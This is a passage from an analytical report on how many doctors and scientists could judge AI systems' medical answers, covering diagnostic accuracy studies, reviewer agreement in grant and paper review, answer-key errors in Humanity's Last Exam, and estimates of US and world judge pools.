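| *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* | 150 primary-care cases | Physicians | 36.7% to 63.9%, by complexity | 78.9% to 83.5% (Doctorina) |

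OpenAI has since replaced most of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. o1-preview was already old when *Science* published the results in April 2026, 16 months after the preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The newest models in Microsoft's *Science* study were GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has released newer ones since.

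VirasoroVirtual reports that GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the complex cases right and gained only about four points from the panel. The panel raised GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to 69%. The difference between strong and weak models was larger than the gain from the panel. On the study's emergency cases, the panel did not clearly improve accuracy or cost for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

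### Making a diagnosis and recognising one

These experiments measured how often doctors make the right diagnosis. A doctor judging an AI system has to recognise the right diagnosis, which should be easier because the system has already proposed a candidate. The number of doctors who can judge the system depends on how much easier this is.

If recognising a correct diagnosis were no easier than making one, generalists would be very poor judges of AI diagnoses. In the *Science* figures, the AI system gets 83 of 100 cases right and a generalist gets 36. If her 36 right answers are spread evenly across the cases, a generalist who accepts an AI diagnosis only when it matches her own would accept about 30 of the 83 correct ones and reject the other 53. Even if all 36 fell on cases that the AI system also got right, she would still reject 47 correct diagnoses. At most 17 of the AI system's answers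 are wrong, so most of her rejections would be mistakes.

Real judges can reconsider after seeing the AI system's answer, but limited evidence suggests that many don't do so enough. Brodeur and colleagues compare their model with results from an earlier study, in which 50 generalists worked on six cases that had never been made public. The median score was 74% for doctors with conventional resources and 76% for doctors who could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. If the doctors using GPT-4 had recognised its better answers, their scores should have been much closer to 92%.

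The scores covered the written reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, and some doctors may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, so the study did not test only whether doctors could recognize a correct answer. On the management cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone (41% and 42%).

A judge can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong suggestion. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI system made doctors more accurate overall but also led them to accept some wrong suggestions. A developer who measures only how often judges agree with the AI system therefore can't tell good judgement from deference. A better check is to include some cases where the system's answer is known to be wrong and count how many each judge catches.

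The most important errors are the ones doctors and AI systems share. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, all five AI systems missed the diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, every physician response was also wrong. More doctors of the same kind would probably not have helped, at least if they had to find the diagnosis themselves.

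### Specialists and generalists as judges

None of these studies had specialists and generalists grade the same diagnoses, so the case for specialist judges rests mainly on inference. A specialist has seen the disease before and knows which conditions doctors confuse with it. In HealthBench, doctors agreed no more often within their own specialty than outside it, but they were checking written criteria, mostly on routine questions. Deciding whether a patient's kidney failure fits a rare inflammation of the blood vessels depends much more on experience with such patients.

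Specialist judges are also generalists outside their own field. *Hx2Dx* (2026) turned 1,000 NEJM cases into conversations and used an LLM to assign each to a specialty. Infectious diseases accounted for 236 cases, oncology for 175, haematology for 89, rheumatology for 79 and neurology for 71. An infectious disease specialist would therefore judge outside her field in about three quarters of the cases. A developer who wanted a specialist for every case would need doctors from more than 16 specialties, even before dividing oncology into subspecialties.

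The accuracy of AI systems also depends on the specialty. Seven models averaged 36.1% on the infectious disease cases and 26.9% on the 55 pulmonology (lung) cases. In dermatology, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B each got one of 17 cases right, and Ministral 8B got none. Several of the seven are small models, and the strongest, GLM 5.3 Flash, stayed above 42% in every specialty. Small models can be good graders, but these results suggest that they should not grade hard diagnoses without the answer key.

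### When the answer arrives later

Sometimes a reference standard is available only months later, when the course of the illness has made the diagnosis clear. Once there is one, judging a diagnosis mostly means comparing it with the reference, which takes far less expertise than making a diagnosis.

The comparison still takes some medical knowledge, such as recognizing that "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*" describe the same heart infection. Nori and colleagues had o3 score each diagnosis from 1 to 5 with a physician-written rubric, and they counted a 4 or 5 as correct. A 4 meant that the diagnosis missed a detail but would have led to largely the same treatment. A 3 meant an error serious enough to change the tests or the outlook.

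Physicians on the Microsoft team then checked 56 of the AI system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with o3, the automated grader, on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. Given the correct diagnoses, physicians and the automated grader therefore reached nearly the same verdicts on cases that most generalists could not solve.

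Marking a list of possible diagnoses is harder, because a near miss may deserve some credit. In the NEJM experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians gave the same score to 84% of lists. The two who graded the lists for emergency patients agreed on only 54%. Part of the difference may be that emergency records are messier than published cases. Both pairs used a scale with several grades, so a disagreement could be as small as whether a diagnosis was "exact" or "very close".

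A developer can store an AI system's diagnoses on the day a patient arrives and mark them months later, once the correct diagnosis is known. One patient in the Boston study had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after first improving. KIOS reports that the medical team suspected the medication wasn't working, while the AI model pointed, correctly, to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. A judge would have had to choose between two plausible explanations that day, but any doctor could have marked them afterwards.

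Microsoft plans a larger version of this with the same Boston hospital. According to VirasoroVirtual, patients who agree will use the system alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

Later evidence can be one-sided, however, because patients get a confirming test only if a doctor orders it. Suppose an AI system suggests a rare disease in 50 patients. Doctors find the suggestion convincing in ten of them and order the test, which is positive in six. Nobody knows whether the other 40 have the disease. Marking those 40 as wrong would penalise the system for any case it spotted and the doctors missed. Leaving them out would give it a score of 60% that applies only to patients whose doctors found its suggestion convincing. The fair solution is to test a random sample of the 40, but that costs money and may mean an invasive test for someone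 who doesn't need it.

### Where a reference standard fails

Some conditions have no confirming test. Doctors diagnose migraine and most psychiatric illnesses from the patient's account, using agreed lists of symptoms, and many emergency patients recover before anyone finds out what was wrong. The usual substitute is a panel of experts, but that still requires finding qualified judges. Brodeur and colleagues used a panel that estimated, from published studies, how likely a disease was before and after a test. They compared the panel's figures with estimates by 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than the AI model's, so a panel picked at random from that group might have set a very different standard.

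A reference standard also shows only whether the final answer was right. In svetatnazdraveto.bg's *Изкуствен интелект с по-точна диагноза от лекарите в спешнaта медицина*, a Bulgarian report on the Boston study, Peter Brodeur warns that a model can find the right diagnosis while proposing unnecessary tests that put the patient at risk. In Microsoft's study, o3 working alone ordered tests and visits costing $7,850 per patient, more than two and a half times what the doctors spent. Some of those tests would have been painful or risky, and a grader who saw only the diagnosis would not know about them.

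Correct diagnoses and good care are only weakly related. In the primary-care study, the correlation between whether Doctorina's diagnosis was right and its score for choosing tests was 0.24, and the correlation with its treatment score was 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends scoring diagnosis, tests, treatment, risk and safety separately.

A judge who relies on how clearly a model explains its reasoning can overestimate how safe it is. Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians use a validated 10-point scale to score how clearly o1-preview set out its reasoning on teaching cases. The model got full marks 78 of 80 times, and attending physicians 28 of 80. But when the researchers counted the dangerous diagnoses each had listed for patients who had just arrived, the model was not significantly better than the doctors.

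The reference answer can also be wrong, and then every judge who trusts it makes the same mistake. The seven primary-care cases that every physician and every AI system missed may have been very hard, but the case descriptions may also have left out something essential, or the answer key may have been wrong. A grader using the key would not notice either problem, so someone with deep knowledge of the disease has to reread the case. A developer could save specialists' time by sending them only the cases where good doctors and good AI systems all disagree with the key.

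Biopsies have the same weakness, since pathologists sometimes read a borderline sample differently the second time. An AI system may also have seen published answers in training and could repeat an error from memory. To check for memorisation, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on NEJM cases from before and after the end of its training data. The model found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. That difference could easily be chance, but there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect.

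### Confirming a rare disease

OTC deficiency, the illness of the two-year-old boy in the first section, shows how the need for a specialist changes as evidence comes in. The OTC enzyme makes citrulline as part of turning ammonia into urea. Without the enzyme, citrulline in the blood falls. One of the enzyme's unused ingredients enters another pathway that produces orotic acid, which appears in the urine. High ammonia with low citrulline and high orotic acid therefore points to OTC deficiency. If orotic acid is not raised, the fault is more likely in an earlier step of the same process.

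Specialists then look for a harmful variant in the OTC gene. If the laboratory finds one already linked to the disease, the diagnosis is practically certain. Ordinary sequencing misses some cases, for example when the fault lies in DNA that controls the gene. Doctors may then measure the enzyme in a liver sample.

Suppose an AI system reads the boy's first blood results, correctly diagnoses OTC deficiency, and advises waiting for the genetic report before treating him. That advice could kill him, because ammonia can damage the brain long before a genetic result comes back. A specialist in metabolic disease would see the danger at once, as would many paediatricians who know the emergency protocol. Any doctor could later confirm the diagnosis from the genetic report, but a grader who checked only the diagnosis would miss the danger.

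The confirming test can also mislead, especially in girls. The OTC gene is on the X chromosome, and each of a girl's liver cells uses only one of her two X chromosomes. A girl with one faulty copy of the gene therefore has both healthy and affected patches in her liver, and the biopsy needle may sample a healthy one. A normal enzyme result would then count against a correct diagnosis. A judge would need to know this to mark the AI system's diagnosis as correct, and fewer than 200 doctors in the United States hold the certificate for this field.

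## Who can judge research-grade medical reasoning

People other than physician-scientists can also judge research-grade medical answers. A PhD scientist can assess many proposed disease mechanisms, and a panel of clinicians and a statistician can assess most trial designs. But even well-qualified experts often disagree about the quality of research, and the experiment that would settle a disagreement may take years.

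### What a judge needs to know

The knowledge a judge needs depends on the proposal. Recognising that skin cells are no use for testing the two-year-old boy's gene variant requires knowledge of biochemistry and laboratory experience. A PhD scientist who has never treated a patient may have more of both than a paediatrician.

Trial designs usually call for several kinds of knowledge. Suppose an AI system proposes a trial for pregnant women on dialysis who need a drug to prevent blood clots. Thirty women would get low-molecular-weight heparin, 30 would get ordinary heparin, which depends much less on the kidneys, and the researchers would count the clots. The plan has at least three flaws:

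- **It is too small.** If 10% of women had a clot on one drug and 5% on the other, the trial would expect three clots in one group and one or two in the other. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 430 women in each group. A statistician would notice this.
- **It ignores the dialysis machine.** Patients often receive heparin during dialysis to keep their blood from clotting in the equipment, so some women would get more of the drug than the plan allows for. A kidney specialist would notice this.
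- **It doesn't mention labour.** A recent dose of heparin can make an epidural unsafe, so the plan must explain what happens when a woman goes into labour. An obstetrician would notice this.

A judge of a new hypothesis also has to know what other researchers have tried. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, point out that much of this knowledge is never published, because it consists of failed experiments, rejected grants and abandoned notebooks. A scientist in the field may know that two laboratories tried an idea and gave up, which an outside judge couldn't learn by searching the literature.

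### Whether the judge has to be a physician-scientist

The argument that only physician-scientists can judge these answers has three premises: judging them takes bedside knowledge, it takes research skill, and one person must have both.

Bedside knowledge matters for the heparin trial but hardly at all for the skin-cell experiment. Some evidence for the first premise comes from Dickler and colleagues, who found that 67% of NIH grant holders with an MD did clinical research, compared with 39% of those with a PhD. Garrison and Ley also cite a 2013 study in which grants to investigators with MDs were twice as likely to include human subjects.

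These figures measure what researchers work on, not how well they judge research. Doctors may do more clinical research simply because they have patients. Dickler and colleagues also counted work on human tissue as clinical research, and a scientist can do that without meeting a patient. PhD scientists are so numerous that they may lead most clinical projects, even though a smaller percentage of them do clinical research. If Dickler's percentages held for the people who won their first major NIH grant in 2020, about 320 physicians and 660 other scientists would be doing clinical research. The 39 per cent of non-physician scientists who do clinical research presumably know something about patients or work with people who do.

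The premise about research skill is stronger. Most doctors do no research, and certification examinations can't test whether a doctor would spot a flawed experiment. But this premise only rules out doctors without research experience, not PhD scientists and statisticians, who also have the skill.

The third premise is the crux, because a mixed panel has both kinds of knowledge. The best case for a single judge is a flaw that someone can see only by combining two facts. Suppose an AI system proposes testing a drug for OTC deficiency by comparing ammonia levels in treated and untreated children. A clinician knows that some parents relax a strict low-protein diet when a child seems well. A statistician knows that a change in behaviour after treatment starts can hide the treatment's effect. If parents of treated children relaxed the diet, ammonia levels could be the same in both groups even though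 the drug worked. Someone who knew both facts might see the problem at once, but on a panel the clinician would have to mention the diet without knowing that it mattered, or the statistician would have to ask about it.

Panels can reduce this risk by discussing a proposal before they score it. Relying on one physician-scientist is also risky, because physician-scientists have the combined knowledge only in their own field. A kidney specialist who runs trials, for example, would probably notice the heparin trial's size and the dialysis problem but could miss the epidural.

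Garrison and Ley report that physician-scientists have won 37% of Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine, 41% of Lasker Awards for basic science and 61% of Lasker Awards for clinical science. Those shares are high for a group that wins about a quarter of first major NIH grants, so combining medicine with research seems to help people make discoveries, particularly clinical ones. The prizes are weaker evidence of an ability to judge research, and other scientists won most of the Nobels.

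A fairly simple direct test would be to plant known flaws in a set of proposals, give them to physician-scientists, PhD scientists and mixed panels, and count how many flaws each group finds. Until someone does this, a mixed panel seems a reasonable choice for most questions, with a physician-scientist on it when patients' treatment or behaviour could affect the result.

### How well experts agree about research

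Funders have asked experts to judge research proposals for decades, and their records show how reliable one expert's judgement is. For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them. Three of the funders support only medical and health research. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from chance.

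| Funder | Average distance from the group's mean score | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average score, with 4 or 5 reviewers | Reviewers needed for a reliability of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.66 points | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.00 points | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.54 points | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

The last column uses the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability improves as reviewers are added. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, a panel needs 3 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good". For the Foundation Dam, where *r* is 0.18, that is 3 × 0.82 ÷ 0.18 = 13.7, or 14 people. With 8 to 14 reviewers per proposal, scoring 100 AI research proposals would take 800 to 1,400 reviews.

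Reviewers' scores can be close together and still be unreliable. The Foundation Dam's reviewers agreed most closely, but their scores were the least reliable, because its applications scored so similarly that small differences of opinion were enough to change their order. The same problem may arise with AI systems if their proposals are similar in quality. A developer would probably need fewer judges to check a proposal for a fatal flaw than to rank ten good proposals.

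Choosing reviewers more carefully seems to help little. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, much as doctors' strictness explained little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Outside experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. Specialists may find more to dispute in a proposal, and panel members may learn a common standard by scoring many applications together. Funders didn't assign reviewers at random, so the study can't separate these explanations.

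*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also found no benefit from expertise when it measured how often pairs of reviewers agreed that an application was good enough to fund. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of this gap arises because few applications pass a high threshold, so a small difference in opinion often moves a good one below it. Still, judges seem more dependable at rejecting weak proposals than at identifying excellent ones.

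These results are typical. Hesselberg and colleagues cite single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found high agreement among reviewers of applications for European Union research fellowships and training grants, both before and after they met to discuss their scores. The paper suggests that the high quality of the applications may be part of the reason.

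In some studies, panel discussions reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. This can happen if members move towards whoever argues most confidently, since another panel might then agree on a different score. A developer who uses a mixed panel should therefore collect individual scores before the discussion and use the discussion to share facts.

Reviewers of research papers disagree too. In Bao and colleagues' study of 26,731 submissions to 46 academic conferences, in fields from computer science to medicine, two reviewers comparing the same pair of submissions preferred the same one 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *ClinAlign*, any two doctors agreed about 70% of the time on which of two answers to a health question was better. The tasks differ, but the gap fits the idea that research is harder to judge than health advice.

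### Whether reviewers' scores predict results

There is only weak evidence that proposals with higher average scores lead to better research, as they should if reviewers who disagree are still right on average. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a randomised trial, cites a review by Guthrie and colleagues that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". It also cites a Cochrane review that found little evidence on the effects of grant review.

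Reviewers' predictions are hard to study because rejected projects often never happen. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 biomedical applications that reviewers had scored between 1999 and 2006. These were the 11% of 2,063 applications that won funding, so nobody can say how often scientists would have cited the other 1,836 if they had gone ahead. Funded applications also tend to have similar scores, which makes it hard to test whether scores predict citations. Citations are an imperfect measure too, because researchers may cite a mistaken but interesting paper hundreds of times.

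Judges who predict poorly can still be useful. If a statistician says that a trial of 60 women is too small, anyone can check that with a calculation. Reviewers are much less reliable when they predict which of several sound projects will matter most.

### Errors in questions that experts wrote

A developer might avoid such disagreements by asking experts to write hard research questions with definite answers, but the experts can get the answers wrong. The Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors made Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions, about 18% of them in biology, medicine and chemistry. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes and that a question qualified only if leading LLMs failed to answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then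 assessed the questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

Keeping only the questions that LLMs fail also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. If LLMs solve 85% of the 950 sound questions, about 143 of those remain. Nearly all 50 faulty questions also remain, because LLMs will almost never match a wrong key. The share with a wrong key rises from 5% to about 26%. In the real test, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed this filter, or 19%, the same proportion as in the example.

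In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse used its own AI literature-search agent and independent experts. They found that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

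The test's makers replied that, in their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole test by having students at leading US universities solve samples of 200 questions, then discussing apparent errors with the question writers until they reached consensus.

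The makers argue mainly that one reviewer can easily be wrong, for example by missing a decades-old paper that supports an answer. They add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outside reviewers can't check in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are fair criticisms of FutureHouse's method, but question writers took part in the makers' consensus process and had a reason to defend their answers. The true error rate for the biology and chemistry questions is probably between 18% and 30%, unless the question writers knew things their critics didn't.

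Either figure is high for questions that were supposed to have one clear answer. If 18% of the answer key were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 82%, and a developer who trained on that key would reward wrong answers. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of checked questions. HLE's makers removed or revised faulty questions, offered rewards for reporting errors and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep updating.

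### Scientists as judges of AI-generated hypotheses

The largest study of scientists' opinions of AI research ideas is by Bao and colleagues. They took 121,640 preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed), 88% of them in biology or medicine, and had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses from each paper's background and research question. The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated up to five of these hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true, and whether they would adopt them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

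The scientists spent an average of 15 minutes each, or about 1,700 hours in total, so thousands of qualified people will judge research ideas if the work is short and concerns their own field. But fewer than one scientist responded for every 18 preprints. Respondents resembled non-respondents on every observable characteristic, but may have been more interested in AI.

Authors know the background to their own papers better than anyone, but they have a stake in them. They rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel, more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. Scientists whose work was cited more often were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they didn't rate the ideas' quality lower. A developer should therefore ask judges about specific qualities rather than whether they like a proposal, and should include judges who haven't published on the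 question.

Smaller studies show how thin other expert panels are.

| Study | Judges | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 6,749 scientists | AI hypotheses based on their own papers | Not reported between scientists |
| *BioDisco* (2025) | 4 immunology and 5 cardiovascular experts | 10 AI hypotheses in each field | Cardiovascular experts differed on the novelty of some |
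| *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) | 1 expert in computational drug discovery | AI hypotheses about kidney cancer | Impossible to measure with one judge |
| *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) | 2 to 4 experts per proposal | 98 research proposals outside medicine, half by AI | 0.26 for novelty, 0.12 for feasibility |

The figures in the last row are correlations between two random halves of each proposal's ratings. Each half often contained a single rating, so the figures are close to the reliability of one reviewer. The figure for novelty is within the range for the Norwegian medical funders.

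The kidney-cancer study also shows how hard it is to write a rubric for new ideas. Its expert gave ideas high marks for novelty if nobody had published them, but a quality score of 3 out of 5 required supporting evidence from the same dataset, and a 4 required it from a different one. An idea that nobody had tested could therefore lose marks for quality because it was new.

Automated graders have not solved the shortage of judges. When Bao and colleagues gave three LLMs the scientists' rubric, the correlation between the LLMs' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. In *HypoKG* (2026), two LLM judges scored 13,200 biomedical hypotheses, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.67 to 0.84. The two studies used different hypotheses, but together they suggest that LLMs can agree with each other without agreeing with experts.

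A small model trained on the scientists' own ratings did better as a grader. On pairs of biology hypotheses it had not seen, it picked the one the scientist preferred 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for likelihood of being true. Bao and colleagues compare this with the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but the comparison is rough because those reviewers were judging whole papers. The model learned what scientists believed, and the study did not test whether any of the hypotheses were true.

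### Why checking takes so long

A research-grade answer has no reference standard until someone runs the right experiment. For the boy's gene variant, growing liver-like cells with the altered DNA might take months, and a negative result could mean that the variant is harmless or that the cells were a poor model. The heparin trial would need about 860 women. If a network of hospitals enrolled 40 a year, recruitment alone would take more than 21 years.

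Developers can shorten the wait by giving an AI system only what researchers knew before a certain date and comparing its proposals with later results, which it must not have seen in training. The method works only for ideas that someone chose to test. Researchers are also less likely to publish when they find no effect, so there might be no paper to confirm a correct prediction that a drug would do nothing. Bao and colleagues found that, on average, 74% of medical papers from 2010 to 2025 reported no null result in their abstracts.

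Another option is to use trials that have finished enrolling patients but have not reported results. The AI system and the human judges could each predict the outcome and explain their reasoning, and the results would later show how well both had done. This would take months instead of decades, but it would test the ability to predict the results of other people's trials, not the ability to design a new one.

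## How large the pool is at each level

About 905,000 doctors in the United States can judge routine clinical answers, and about 810,000 specialists can judge difficult diagnoses, each in their own field. Between 4,700 and 131,000 can judge research-grade reasoning, depending on how much research experience a judge needs.

These are estimates of how many people could do the work, whether or not they have the time or would agree to it. The low and high values mostly come from stricter and looser assumptions, so they are not statistical margins of error.

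### Routine answers in the United States

The estimates start from the 1,044,078 active physicians AAMC counted in 2025. The central estimate includes only the 905,452 of them who mainly treat patients, on the assumption that doctors in daily practice know the guidelines for common problems in their field.

The low value, about 780,000, leaves out 13.7% of doctors to allow for those who would not trust their own judgement. In the German study of flashcard questions, the typical doctor declined to judge that percentage of the hardest answers. The adjustment is rough because it treats a share of answers as a share of people. The high value, 1.2 million, includes every active physician and the 167,000 residents.

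### Difficult diagnoses in the United States

ABMS counted 1,025,104 diplomates in June 2025, of whom 304,000 were 65 or older. AAMC's figures can be used to estimate how many of these older diplomates still work. AAMC reports that 24.3% of active physicians are 65 or older, which is about 254,000 people and leaves 790,000 younger ones. The 715,000 diplomates under 65 equal about 90% of those younger physicians. If 90% of the older active physicians are also certified, about 229,000 diplomates aged 65 or older still work and 75,000 have stopped.

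Adding the 229,000 to the 715,000 gives the high value of 944,000 working diplomates, which counts everyone under 65 with a certificate as working.

The central estimate includes two more deductions. About 87% of active physicians mainly treat patients, and applying that share to working diplomates leaves 819,000. Subtracting the roughly 8,000 diplomates who are medical physicists or laboratory geneticists, not doctors who diagnose patients, leaves about 811,000. ABMS put the number of diplomates in continuing certification at a similar 796,162 in June 2026, although that is a slightly different group.

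The low value, 430,000, excludes everyone aged 65 or older and everyone in primary care, which accounts for 31% of physicians in Browne's survey data. It excludes primary care because generalists solved only 36% of Microsoft's published cases, even with reference materials. The central estimate includes primary care physicians because some hard diagnoses are unusual forms of common diseases, which a family doctor or general internist may know best.

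No one in this pool can judge more than a small part of medicine, so the count for a single specialty is more useful. Internal medicine is the largest specialty, and its central estimate is ABIM's count of 231,267 licensed doctors with a valid certificate. The low estimate of 182,000 leaves out lifetime certificates, and the high estimate of 302,000 includes licensed doctors whose certificates have lapsed.

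Clinical genetics has one of the smallest pools. It had 1,521 certified doctors with US addresses in June 2025, and another 102 people passed that year's examination, which gives a high value of about 1,620. If 8% have stopped work, as the calculation above implies for all diplomates, about 1,500 remain. *The 2019 US medical genetics workforce* reports that 58% of the 491 practising clinical geneticists who answered its survey spent more than half their time on clinical duties. Counting only 58% of the 1,500 gives a low value of 870. Internal medicine therefore has about 150 times as many potential judges as clinical genetics.

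### Research-grade reasoning in the United States

The three definitions of a physician-scientist based on working time give very different pools.

- **Narrow:** about 4,700 doctors spend more than half their time on research. The low value is 2,800, the bottom of the survey's confidence interval. The high value is 12,300, the number who named research as their main activity in the AMA data reported by Garrison and Ley, because the survey may have reached too few researchers.
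- **Middle:** about 21,500 spend more than a tenth of their time on research. Browne's confidence interval for the share who spend a tenth or less is 79.2% to 87.2%, which implies between 16,800 and 27,300 doctors above that threshold.
- **Broad:** about 131,000 do any research, with an interval of 118,000 to 145,000.

These figures use the 2020 total of active physicians. Using the 2025 total would raise them to 5,200, 24,000 and 146,000, but would assume that the number of researchers has grown with the profession. The AMA count of researchers fell while the profession grew, so the 2020 total is the safer base.

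In 2020, PhDs without a medical degree won about three times as many first R01-equivalent grants as doctors did. If that ratio held among all researchers, adding these PhDs would make each pool about four times as large, at least for questions about disease mechanisms.

### From the United States to the world

An estimated 15.1 million doctors were working worldwide in 2023. If 87% of them mainly treat patients, as in the United States, about 13.1 million could judge routine answers. The low value, 9.8 million, is the bottom of the uncertainty interval for the number of doctors, after the same two deductions as for the United States. The high value, 18.2 million, is the top of that interval.

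There is no world register of specialists or research doctors, so the other estimates use US percentages. These are probably too high for poorer countries, where doctors have fewer chances to specialise or do research. High-income countries have about 1.1 billion people and 36.5 doctors per 10,000, or about four million doctors. The low estimates apply the low US percentages to those four million, and the high estimates apply the high US percentages to all 15.1 million doctors worldwide.

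The central values use the central US percentages for high-income countries and half those percentages elsewhere. Using the full percentages in high-income countries has some support, since the share of doctors whose main job is research is about as high in Japan as in the United States. Halving them elsewhere is a guess that allows for the many specialists and researchers in countries such as China without assuming that they are as common there as in the United States.

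| Level | US low | US central | US high | World low | World central | World high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine clinical answers | 780,000 | 905,000 | 1.2 million | 9.8 million | 13.1 million | 18.2 million |
| Difficult diagnoses, all specialties | 430,000 | 810,000 | 940,000 | 1.6 million | 7.4 million | 13.7 million |
| Internal medicine only | 182,000 | 231,000 | 302,000 | – | – | – |
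| Clinical genetics only | 870 | 1,500 | 1,620 | – | – | – |
| Research-grade, narrow | 2,800 | 4,700 | 12,300 | 12,000 | 48,000 | 200,000 |
| Research-grade, middle | 16,800 | 21,500 | 27,300 | 72,000 | 220,000 | 440,000 |
| Research-grade, broad | 118,000 | 131,000 | 145,000 | 500,000 | 1.3 million | 2.3 million |

The US figures for routine answers and for the broad research definition are the most reliable, because they need few assumptions beyond a published count or survey. The world figures for specialists and researchers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The true number of specialists is very unlikely to reach the high value, which assumes that doctors everywhere are as likely to be certified as American doctors.

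Whichever value is right, differences in language and national practice make the pool for any single answer much smaller.

### Judges for one sick child

The two-year-old boy with high ammonia raised one question at each level, and the number of Americans who could judge each answer falls steeply.

Paediatricians are the obvious judges of what fluids he should have tonight. PCC's *The Pediatric Workforce* (2026), a set of conference slides, cites American Board of Pediatrics figures of 65,000 primary care paediatricians and 24,000 subspecialists under 70, or 89,000 in all. Some of these have non-clinical jobs, and 7,000 of the primary care group have no certificate. Allowing for both gives a low value of about 71,000. The high value of 137,000 adds to the full 89,000 the 48,000 diplomates in emergency medicine, who are often the first doctors to see such a child.

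Only a specialist in inherited metabolic disease can judge the diagnosis before the liver sample confirms it, and at most 189 people hold that certificate. The low value is 110, which assumes that 58% of them spend most of their time with patients, the same share as among clinical geneticists in general. The high value is 772, the number of genetics diplomates who are also certified in paediatrics, according to ABMS's *Cross-Certification Summary Of Diplomates* (2024). Many of them will have treated metabolic disease during their training. Once the liver result arrives, nearly all of the 89,000 paediatricians could mark the diagnosis right or wrong.

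The smallest pool is the doctors who can judge answers to the research question of how to test whether the new variant causes the disease. Nobody has counted them. The National Academies' *Trends in the Pediatric Physician–Scientist Workforce* (2023) notes that little information is available on researchers in paediatric subspecialties.

In the 2019 survey, 73% of clinical geneticists worked in academic medical centres, and about 24% of all doctors with an academic affiliation do some research. Applying both percentages to the 189 certificate holders gives a rough estimate of 33 people. The low estimate is four, if these specialists are no more likely than other doctors to spend over a tenth of their time on research. The high estimate is 135, if we start from the 772 paediatricians with a genetics certificate.

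The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an NIH-funded research programme for patients whose illnesses doctors have been unable to diagnose, offers a rough check on the size of the pool. *Participation in a national diagnostic research study* lists 12 clinical sites and four core laboratories, one of which uses model organisms to investigate whether patients' gene variants cause disease. If each site and laboratory had two suitable judges, there would be 32, some of them PhD scientists.

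Even these teams often fail to find a diagnosis. According to *Beyond race*, the network had evaluated more than 1,500 people by December 2021 and diagnosed 505 of them. The few people best placed to judge a proposed explanation for the boy's illness would therefore sometimes not know whether it was right.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middle research-level estimate, 21,500 US doctors, and changes one assumption at a time.

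| Change | Resulting pool |
|---|---|
| Narrow definition instead of middle | 4,700 |
| Broad definition instead of middle | 131,000 |
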